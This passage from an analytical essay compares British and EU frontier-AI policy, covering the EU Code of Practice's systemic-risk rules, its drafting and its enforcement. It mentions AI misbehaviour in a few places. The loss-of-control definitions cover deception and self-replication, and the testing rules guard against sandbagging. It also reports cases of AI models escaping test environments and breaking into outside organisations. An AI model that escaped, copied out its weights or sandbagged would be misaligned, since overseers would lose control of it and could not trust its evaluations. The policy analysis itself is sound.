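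The EU used the New Delhi summit largely to promote its own industry. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, launched a competition to develop large European models and an office to connect European companies with Indian IT workers. It does not mention severe risks. This fits the view that the EU was also turning towards growth, and it makes the Paris split look less like one between a cautious Europe and a commercial Britain.

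Three more international texts followed in autumn 2026:

| Text | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 (first signatories) | No | Yes | No |
| Paris declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 | Yes | No | No |
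| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

Von der Leyen signed the September text, which called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and its first signatories. Britain was not among them, although Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Britain's earlier complaint that the Paris statement ignored security did not apply to this text, which was almost entirely about dangerous models. The demand for mandatory testing may have been the obstacle, since Britain had no law requiring it.

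In November President Macron gathered leaders and AI companies to agree another declaration. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), did not include Britain, and the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the discussion without mentioning a signature. But the list remained open, and Britain appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day. The declaration names weapons, cyber misuse and loss of control, but developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The US Treasury secretary joined the talks, but the United States did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

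A week later Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

The refusal in Paris was therefore not a complete exception. Across the five texts, Britain matched the United States four times and the EU once. Five texts are too few to prove much, and the count probably exaggerates how far Britain was from the EU. France did not sign the September call either, and the EU's absence in November can hardly mean that it doubted the dangers, because von der Leyen had already signed the more demanding text. The November declaration also shows that Britain was willing to sign without the United States.

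## What the EU code of practice requires for systemic risk

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is far more specific than the summit declarations, which leave AI companies to decide for themselves what to do about dangerous models. Its safety and security chapter sets out what dangers developers of the most capable models have to look for, how they should test for them, and when a danger should prevent a model's release. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

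### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the products and businesses that depend on the model.

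The condition about capabilities rules out many ordinary harms. A chatbot that gives poor tax advice may cost people a lot of money, but weaker chatbots do too, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The risk from a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software is specific to them, at least until weaker models can do the same.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold. With 50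 billion parameters and the same data, it would need 6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it.

The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement that appears on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities directly. Otherwise, a category meant for frontier models would gradually fill with models far behind the frontier.

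Article 55 of the AI Act sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, covering testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The testing must include attacking the model to expose its weaknesses.

### How a voluntary code relates to binding duties

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how secure a model needs to be. The Code fills in those details. Signing it is voluntary, and *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes it as guidance on existing duties that creates no new ones.

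The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that companies that don't sign the Code are still bound by Article 55, and that the Code affects them too because the Commission draws on it when judging their other ways of complying.

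Independent experts drafted the Code, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have both formally confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. It is therefore reasonable to treat the final text as an official EU account of the risks from frontier models.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The chapter names four "specified" systemic risks, which signatories must assess for every model it covers:

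- The CBRN risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making such weapons much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use, or making the result much worse.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model that creates or improves AI systems by itself.
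- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The CBRN and cyber definitions both depend on whether the model makes an attack easier or more damaging, so a model that merely repeats textbook material should not raise much concern. Loss of control, like a CBRN accident, could happen without anyone intending harm.

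The code's definition of manipulation is narrower than the everyday meaning because the targets have to be large populations or people with a lot of power. A chatbot that talks one ordinary user into a bad decision would not meet it. This is the only one of the four definitions that mentions fundamental rights, which manipulation could undermine along with democratic processes.

### The wider list and fundamental rights

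Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. Appendix 1.1 lists the same five broad types as the AI Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, images of child sexual abuse, and risks to privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment and non-human welfare.

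Signatories have much more discretion over the wider list. They must consider the examples, but they then decide which of them are systemic risks for their own models. To put discrimination on its final list, a signatory would have to conclude that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. That is hard to argue, because much weaker models discriminate too. A signatory could reasonably respond that more capable models are used for more important decisions, but the chapter does not require it to reach that conclusion.

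Appendix 1.2 also describes features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. A risk may grow with capability or reach, move faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate damage. Most of these features fit a pandemic or a cyberattack better than a biased hiring tool, although the risk from a hiring tool also grows with its reach.

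The chapter also treats the two lists differently at the next stage. For the four specified risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability at which it will take further precautions, but for other risks it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. So the EU has kept fundamental rights within the definition of systemic risk, but a company can comply with the Code without doing much about them.

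### One model's route to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to release a model called Kestrel in the EU. It trained Kestrel with 2.4 × 10^25 operations and is worried about cyber offence.

The company first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models and defines "risk tiers" for cyber offence. A model reaches tier one if it can help a beginner carry out known attacks. It reaches tier two if it can break into a simulated office network in at least half of its attempts, and tier three if it can do the same to a hardened network. At least one tier must be beyond what Kestrel can do. The company also has to write down which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

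The company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before the release and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission that Kestrel falls under the rules. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something undermines it.

**Identifying the risk** is easy, because cyber offence is already on the compulsory list. The company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one, a criminal gang uses Kestrel to find a flaw in scheduling software that hundreds of hospitals share.

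To analyse the risk, the company gathers background information, such as records of past attacks and what rival models can do, and then tests Kestrel itself. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as a real attacker could, with similar tools, and must guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The drafters considered 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

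Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Suppose the version of Kestrel given to outside evaluators breaks into seven of ten simulated office networks but none of ten hardened ones, which puts it in tier two.

The company then estimates how likely the hospital attack is and how much harm it would do. It can express the result as a probability or just as a label such as "moderate".

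Under the framework, the company may release a tier-two model only if its safeguards reliably block serious attack requests. The outside evaluators get past these safeguards in 3 of 20 attempts, so the risk is not acceptable. The Code then requires the company to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the process.

The company adds a second filter, limits Kestrel's strongest cyber abilities to vetted customers, and repeats the evaluation. This time, none of the evaluators' 40 attempts succeeds. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. If the attempts were independent and the safeguards failed 7 percent of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in 40 attempts. This is one reason the company has to leave a safety margin. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a number.

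In practice, therefore, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to explain its tiers and its decision to the AI Office, which can disagree, but the Code sets no common limit on risk. GovAI found that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make companies' tests for biological risk hard to compare. It also found that programmes for trusted customers, like the one in this example, receive less consistent attention than ordinary releases. The same problems probably apply to cyber offence, since companies assess both risks through the same process.

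### Security, model reports and incidents

Someone who stole Kestrel's weights could run the model without its filters. The company must therefore set a security goal that covers, at a minimum, attacks by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The goal must also cover insiders, including AI models, because a model might try to copy itself to outside computers. The measures include encryption, a register of every copy of the weights, and isolated environments for running the model.

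A company is exempt from these security duties if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Securing such a model would do little good, since thieves could get a more capable one for free.

Before the release, the company also writes a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why Kestrel's risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. It includes the evaluation results, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any reports by outside evaluators. The company must send the report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company does not have to wait for permission to release the model. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

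If the company's next model scores no higher than Kestrel on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests that it is more dangerous, the company can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip some of the work, including the outside evaluation. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish only summaries, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

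Suppose that, two months after the release, a gang does use Kestrel against hospitals. The company's deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and it starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights.
- Ten days for a death.
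- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A company must report a cyber breach sooner than a death, presumably because the drafters considered how quickly harm can spread as well as how bad it is. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

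The Code requires companies to assign responsibility for four separate jobs: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This commitment seems to have confused people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal study of it, with a checklist for companies and comparisons with other safety-critical industries.

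### Who signed

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta had already said it would not sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

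The number of signatures is a poor measure of the safety and security chapter's reach, because many signatories are small companies whose models probably fall outside the systemic risk rules. The absence of Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek matters more. xAI signed only this chapter, which suggests that it found other parts of the Code harder to accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

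Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect and restrict models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

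Days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, its evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's drafters had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone, roughly the number of technical researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The first difficult case had already arisen by July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. One of Anthropic's models then gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

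On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers. Those with systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and, to a large extent, copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

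The Commission's public tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report.

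The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and a model in a laboratory may not be on the market yet. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed its reach.

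The Code is clearer than the Act about models that haven't been released, because signatories promise to manage risk and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. But guidance can't extend the law, so if a court decided that the Act does not cover a model in testing, the Commission might have no way to punish a company for breaking that promise. This would be a serious gap, because loss of control could well happen before release.

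By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They worried that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims. The Kestrel example supports this concern, since the company chose the tiers, selected the outside evaluators and wrote the report.

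Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin as early as December 2026, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies at the start of that month. The Code appears unchanged since July 2025, although its drafters recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years.

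The AI Office has too few staff to pursue everything, so its early choices are some of the best available evidence of EU priorities. Its most prominent safety inquiry is about AI agents that escaped and hacked other organisations, which involves both loss of control and cyber offence. A British minister would have chosen much the same subject, but the Commission was largely responding to the incidents rather than choosing freely. The many questions about copyright show that it was also enforcing rules on matters other than frontier risks.

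### The four risks and AISI's priorities

AISI works on all four of the Code's specified risks, but the two bodies treat some other harms quite differently:

| Subject | In the Code | At AISI |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Specified risk | Priority, though it publishes little on radiological or nuclear dangers |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Priority |
| Cyber offence | Specified risk | Priority |
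| Harmful manipulation | Specified risk, if aimed at large populations or important decision-makers | Research subject, including effects on individual users |
| Child sexual abuse images | Example in the wider list | Priority |
| Fraud | Not named | Priority |
| Discrimination | Example in the wider list | Not a focus since February 2025 |

The lists also have different consequences. AISI can take up a new subject by hiring a team and drop it later without affecting anyone's legal duties. When the EU adds a specified risk, every signatory with a covered model has to define tiers for it, pay for tests and defend the results to a regulator. That may be one reason the EU's compulsory list is so short, and it makes the inclusion of loss of control more significant than another mention in a summit declaration.

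## How the EU code came to name four risks

EU legislators were writing about weapons and uncontrollable AI before anyone had drafted a word of the Code. They did so in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes in its online guide to the law. A recital creates no duties, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles that do. This one describes what systemic risk might include, and its long final sentence lists these dangers:

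- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that can control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

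This list clearly includes three of the Code's four specified risks, as well as disinformation, which is close to the fourth, harmful manipulation. But it also includes bias and privacy, and legislators did not rank the items.

### Where the recital came from

Legislators credited the list to "international approaches" without naming any. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace it to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the phrase about control and human intent also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The dates are consistent with this account. The G7 published its code on 30 October 2023, the Bletchley summit began two days later, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the AI Act that December. The rules on general-purpose models were a late addition to the Act, developed while governments were discussing the same dangers elsewhere.

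Britain can therefore claim some influence on the recital, because it hosted one meeting and belongs to the G7. But the EU also took part in both processes, so it was mostly borrowing from texts it had helped to agree. It also gave discrimination and privacy the same standing as weapons, whereas the Bletchley signatories had left those two risks out of their programme of joint work.

### From six compulsory risks to four

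The AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code, and they published three drafts before the final version. In the table, "required" means every signatory had to assess the risk, and "to consider" means signatories had to think about whether it applied to their models.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
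| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | To consider |
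| Privacy | Optional | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Child sexual abuse images | Open question | To consider | Optional | To consider |

All four final risks were on the compulsory list from the start. The drafters cut the list from six to four by merging one risk into another and removing discrimination. In November they had seemed more likely to lengthen it, since they asked readers which risks to add and how to deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

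The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows how the drafters were choosing which risks to name. A risk had to meet the Act's definition, and was more likely to be chosen if it could spread quickly or was hard to reverse. The drafters also wanted major international reports to have recognised the risk, and someone to have already shown that developers could assess it.

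Discrimination was still on the list in December. The drafters explained that one model could pass illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products built with it. British ministers had made much the same argument in February 2024, using the example of a biased recruitment tool. The AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" should mean the same thing for every developer, including those that did not sign the code.

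In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". The drafters explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote that the risks they had removed were serious, but that the EU could deal with them better through other parts of the AI Act and through its laws on data protection, online platforms and digital competition. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had made a similar argument the month before about dealing with bias outside AISI.

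The third draft left it unclear how optional the appendix was. One measure required companies to assess any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' notes on the appendix referred to risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which a company could have cited to justify ignoring discrimination.

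### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft caused an argument about what the AI Act meant. The European Parliament's negotiators on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, together with Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states under Spain's presidency. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, they argued that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category, but that its developer must then assess all systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. They accused the drafters of confusing these two steps by using a test meant for classifying models to decide which risks to include.

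They also argued that under EU case law only the legislature can settle the essential rules on a subject, so a voluntary code can't narrow a definition that Parliament and the member states have agreed. They wrote that Virkkunen should reject the Code if necessary.

The negotiators are convincing about what they intended, but the wording of the Act weakens their case. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the capability test applies to risks as well as to models. They did not quote those words in the letter. But they had included bias and discrimination in Recital 110, which would be odd if they had thought the definition excluded those risks. The code's drafters could rely on the article and their critics on the recital, and an article normally prevails if the two conflict.

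But the capability test does not fully explain the drafters' choice. Weaker models can write propaganda too, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list. The drafters addressed this by defining manipulation narrowly, and could have tried the same with discrimination.

The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and others objected on more practical grounds in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They answered three arguments for the draft:

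- The drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The campaigners replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse.
- The drafters thought that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. The campaigners replied that such risks also depend on how developers train and adjust the model, and that the Act makes developers responsible even when other companies have duties too.
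- The drafters relied on the capability test, and the campaigners cited the negotiators' letter against it.

They also noticed that outside evaluators would check only the risks that a company had chosen to recognise. This is a good point, because a company that never looks for discrimination is unlikely to find evidence that it should have been looking for it.

Others were angrier. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, wrote that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary", according to DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had taken part in three of the four working groups, thought the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act (CAIDP). MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* had warned that even the December version would give companies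 too much freedom to decide what counted as large-scale election interference.

Some critics in industry raised similar concerns. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, worried that the first draft's list would leave risks with better evidence short of resources (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024)). When the third draft came out, Hugging Face welcomed many of the changes but regretted that the drafters had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, which it thought would be bad for smaller developers and other small organisations. Hugging Face wanted more transparency, so it was not simply objecting that the Code asked too much of companies.

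The largest American developers were lobbying hard against parts of the AI Act at the time. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, believed there was pressure from the United States and thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy President Trump. The campaigners similarly suspected that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Both suspicions are plausible, but neither Benifei nor the campaigners had direct evidence that pressure had changed the list.

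The drafters made some concessions. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day the letter went out and left hopeful. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance and was herself a former member of the European Parliament, praised part of the letter and promised to consult further.

In the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, companies must at least consider discrimination and the other risks that the third draft had made optional, but discrimination does not return to the compulsory list. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that companies must consider. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a compromise but worried about how it would work in practice (Agence Europe's *AI Code of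 Practice*).

### The drafters' British ties

Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the three working groups on systemic risk, and most of them had some connection with Britain:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar had advised a British technology secretary and helped to found AISI.
- Alexander Zacherl had worked at AISI in its early days.
- Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, a British research institute, and had spent time in the Cabinet Office.
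- Marta Ziosi was a researcher at Oxford.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government had commissioned.
- Daniel Privitera, who ran a research centre in Berlin, was the report's lead writer.

The other three were Schaake, Anka Reuel of Stanford, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna. Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Ziosi and Zacherl as vice-chairs. That group probably had the most influence on the list.

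The Code has a striking number of British links for an EU document, and they probably made some difference. Rajkumar and Zacherl had helped to build AISI, whose first testing priorities included all four of the risks that the Code now specifies. But few people in 2024 had much experience of testing frontier models, and AISI had hired a good share of them, so an AI Office looking for experts would have ended up with some former AISI staff whether or not it admired British policy.

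The drafters admired AISI, though the clearest evidence of this concerns its recruitment. In their closing statement, they urged the Commission to copy AISI's headhunting, high pay and quick hiring, and warned that the best candidates would otherwise go to London.

The drafters' backgrounds explain much less about why discrimination was removed from the risks that every signatory had to assess. The same nine people wrote the December draft, which included it, so something other than their backgrounds must have changed by March.

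### The International AI Safety Report and company frameworks

The drafters also read some of the same reports as Britain. In December they included a criterion that major international reports should recognise a risk, and gave four examples: the G7 code, the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, and papers from the UN and the OECD. They dropped this criterion in March, but took their definitions of "open-weight" and "fully open" models from the full International AI Safety Report, published in January.

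The report is a plausible common source, because Britain and the EU had both been involved in it and the people who led it also helped to write the Code. However, it covers far more than four risks, and the campaigners quoted it against the third draft. The harms it described as already well established included scams, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control. A drafter who wanted to limit the requirements to the risks with the best evidence could have used the report to write a very different list.

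Companies' safety frameworks fit the shorter list better because most of them dealt with weapons and cyberattacks and barely covered rights. The link is clear enough in *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample the evaluator METR wrote for an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the third draft and partly on a survey of what companies' policies had in common, and combined the two with little difficulty.

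Britain has an indirect claim here too, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

### British influence, shared expertise or an old EU concern

The EU list ended up no closer to the British position on two of the three changes Britain made in February 2025, which suggests that the drafters were not following British policy. That month, British ministers told AISI to drop bias and to prioritise fraud and child sexual abuse. In March the drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list, which appeared to match the British change. But in the same draft they demoted child sexual abuse images from a risk that companies had to consider to an optional one. They also mentioned large-scale fraud for the first time, as an example of manipulation, but removed it in July.

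The drafters' explanations do not point to Britain either. Their notes on the risk list refer to the AI Act, other EU laws and comments from stakeholders, who made 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The notes never cite AISI's research as a reason for adding or removing a risk. AISI could still have influenced the drafters less visibly, because Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and the drafters understood these to include standards and metrics from AI safety institutes. Such standards and metrics would more naturally affect how companies test for a risk than which risks they must test for.

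The better explanation for the four risks is that the EU was already concerned about them and then hired experts who were even more concerned. British institutions had trained or employed several of those experts, so Britain did influence the code, but mostly through people and shared reports, and much of that influence dated from 2023. The drafters' reading of the law and their wish for a code that companies would sign are both more likely reasons for dropping discrimination from the list than anything that happened in Britain.

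Recital 110 of the AI Act lists weapons, loss of control and discrimination without ranking them. A year later, the Code's drafters had put the first two in a compulsory group and the third in a group that companies could examine and set aside, and the Commission approved the result. The EU was therefore concerned about severe risks before the Code, but the Code was new in giving them priority over discrimination, which brought the EU's rules for frontier models closer to AISI's priorities.

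## Rights and everyday harms in British and EU policy

British ministers and the Code's drafters both gave discrimination a smaller place in their work on frontier models, saying that other laws would deal with it. Those laws have changed since 2024. Britain signed a human rights treaty on AI but had not ratified it by mid-2026, and its main new laws on everyday AI harms concern sexual images. The EU ratified the treaty, then delayed the part of the AI Act that does most to protect rights. It also banned many of the same image tools as Britain.

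### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, two months after Labour took office, Britain and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international treaty designed to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including Britain, and is separate from the EU. According to the Law Gazette, Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, said the treaty would help countries use new technologies "without eroding our oldest values, like human rights and the rule of law".

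Her department promised that British law would improve once the treaty took effect, and that the Online Safety Act, for example, would do more about AI that uses biased data and produces unfair outcomes. In a press release that the law firm Wiggin quotes, the department also presented the treaty as a way to tackle misuse of AI that threatens public services. But it mostly used the EU's language of rights. Five months later, ministers told AISI not to focus on bias.

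The EU has since ratified the treaty. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour in March 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. A Council of Europe leaflet from about that time lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, so it still needed four more ratifications.

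Britain was therefore no slower than other countries, and implementing the treaty was easier for the EU because it could rely on the AI Act. In a February transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he saw no significant obstacles to ratification, only an extensive programme of work. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked how Britain would apply the treaty to private companies, Narayan said the treaty's scope was "still an open question".

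In June, Lord Clement-Jones asked for a ratification date and reminded the government of its promise to enhance existing laws. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave no date. She replied that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and lets countries choose how to implement it, including through sector regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026), which reproduces the Hansard record. She may well be right about the law, but ministers had presented the treaty in 2024 as a reason to improve British law. By 2026 they were presenting it as something British law could already largely satisfy.

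### Britain's focus on particular harms

The question about private companies matters because Britain's Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, as Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out to Narayan. He replied that private bodies must still obey equality law, particularly as employers. She also asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. He cited the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

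Narayan thought AISI's testing of models before release partly made up for this, but discrimination is outside AISI's focus.

Several witnesses to the same inquiry thought this was too little. One complained that the AI Opportunities Action Plan makes "no mention of human rights", according to the UK Parliament record. Others warned that British policy would fail to deal with harms that AI can spread very widely, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-profit Law urged Britain to speed up ratification of the treaty.

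Narayan called the government's approach "harms-focused". Ministers identify a harm, check whether existing law covers it, and fill any gap. His example was chatbots, some of which fell outside the Online Safety Act because they neither connect users with each other nor search the live web, so ministers took a power to bring them within its scope. This approach can produce a rule quickly when the public is angry. It does less for someone refused a loan by an opaque model, since few people will campaign about that.

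Even so, Narayan's evidence shows a British minister putting less emphasis on catastrophe. He called the Bletchley summit a "very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the New Delhi summit's attention to child safety and violence against women and girls. By October, he was discussing severe risks in his speeches again. Breese describes British legislators at that point as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm.

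In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the EU had proposed applying the AI Act "to a limited extent" in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, a set of post-Brexit arrangements. In the same answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he said a joint UK-EU committee would first have to agree.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

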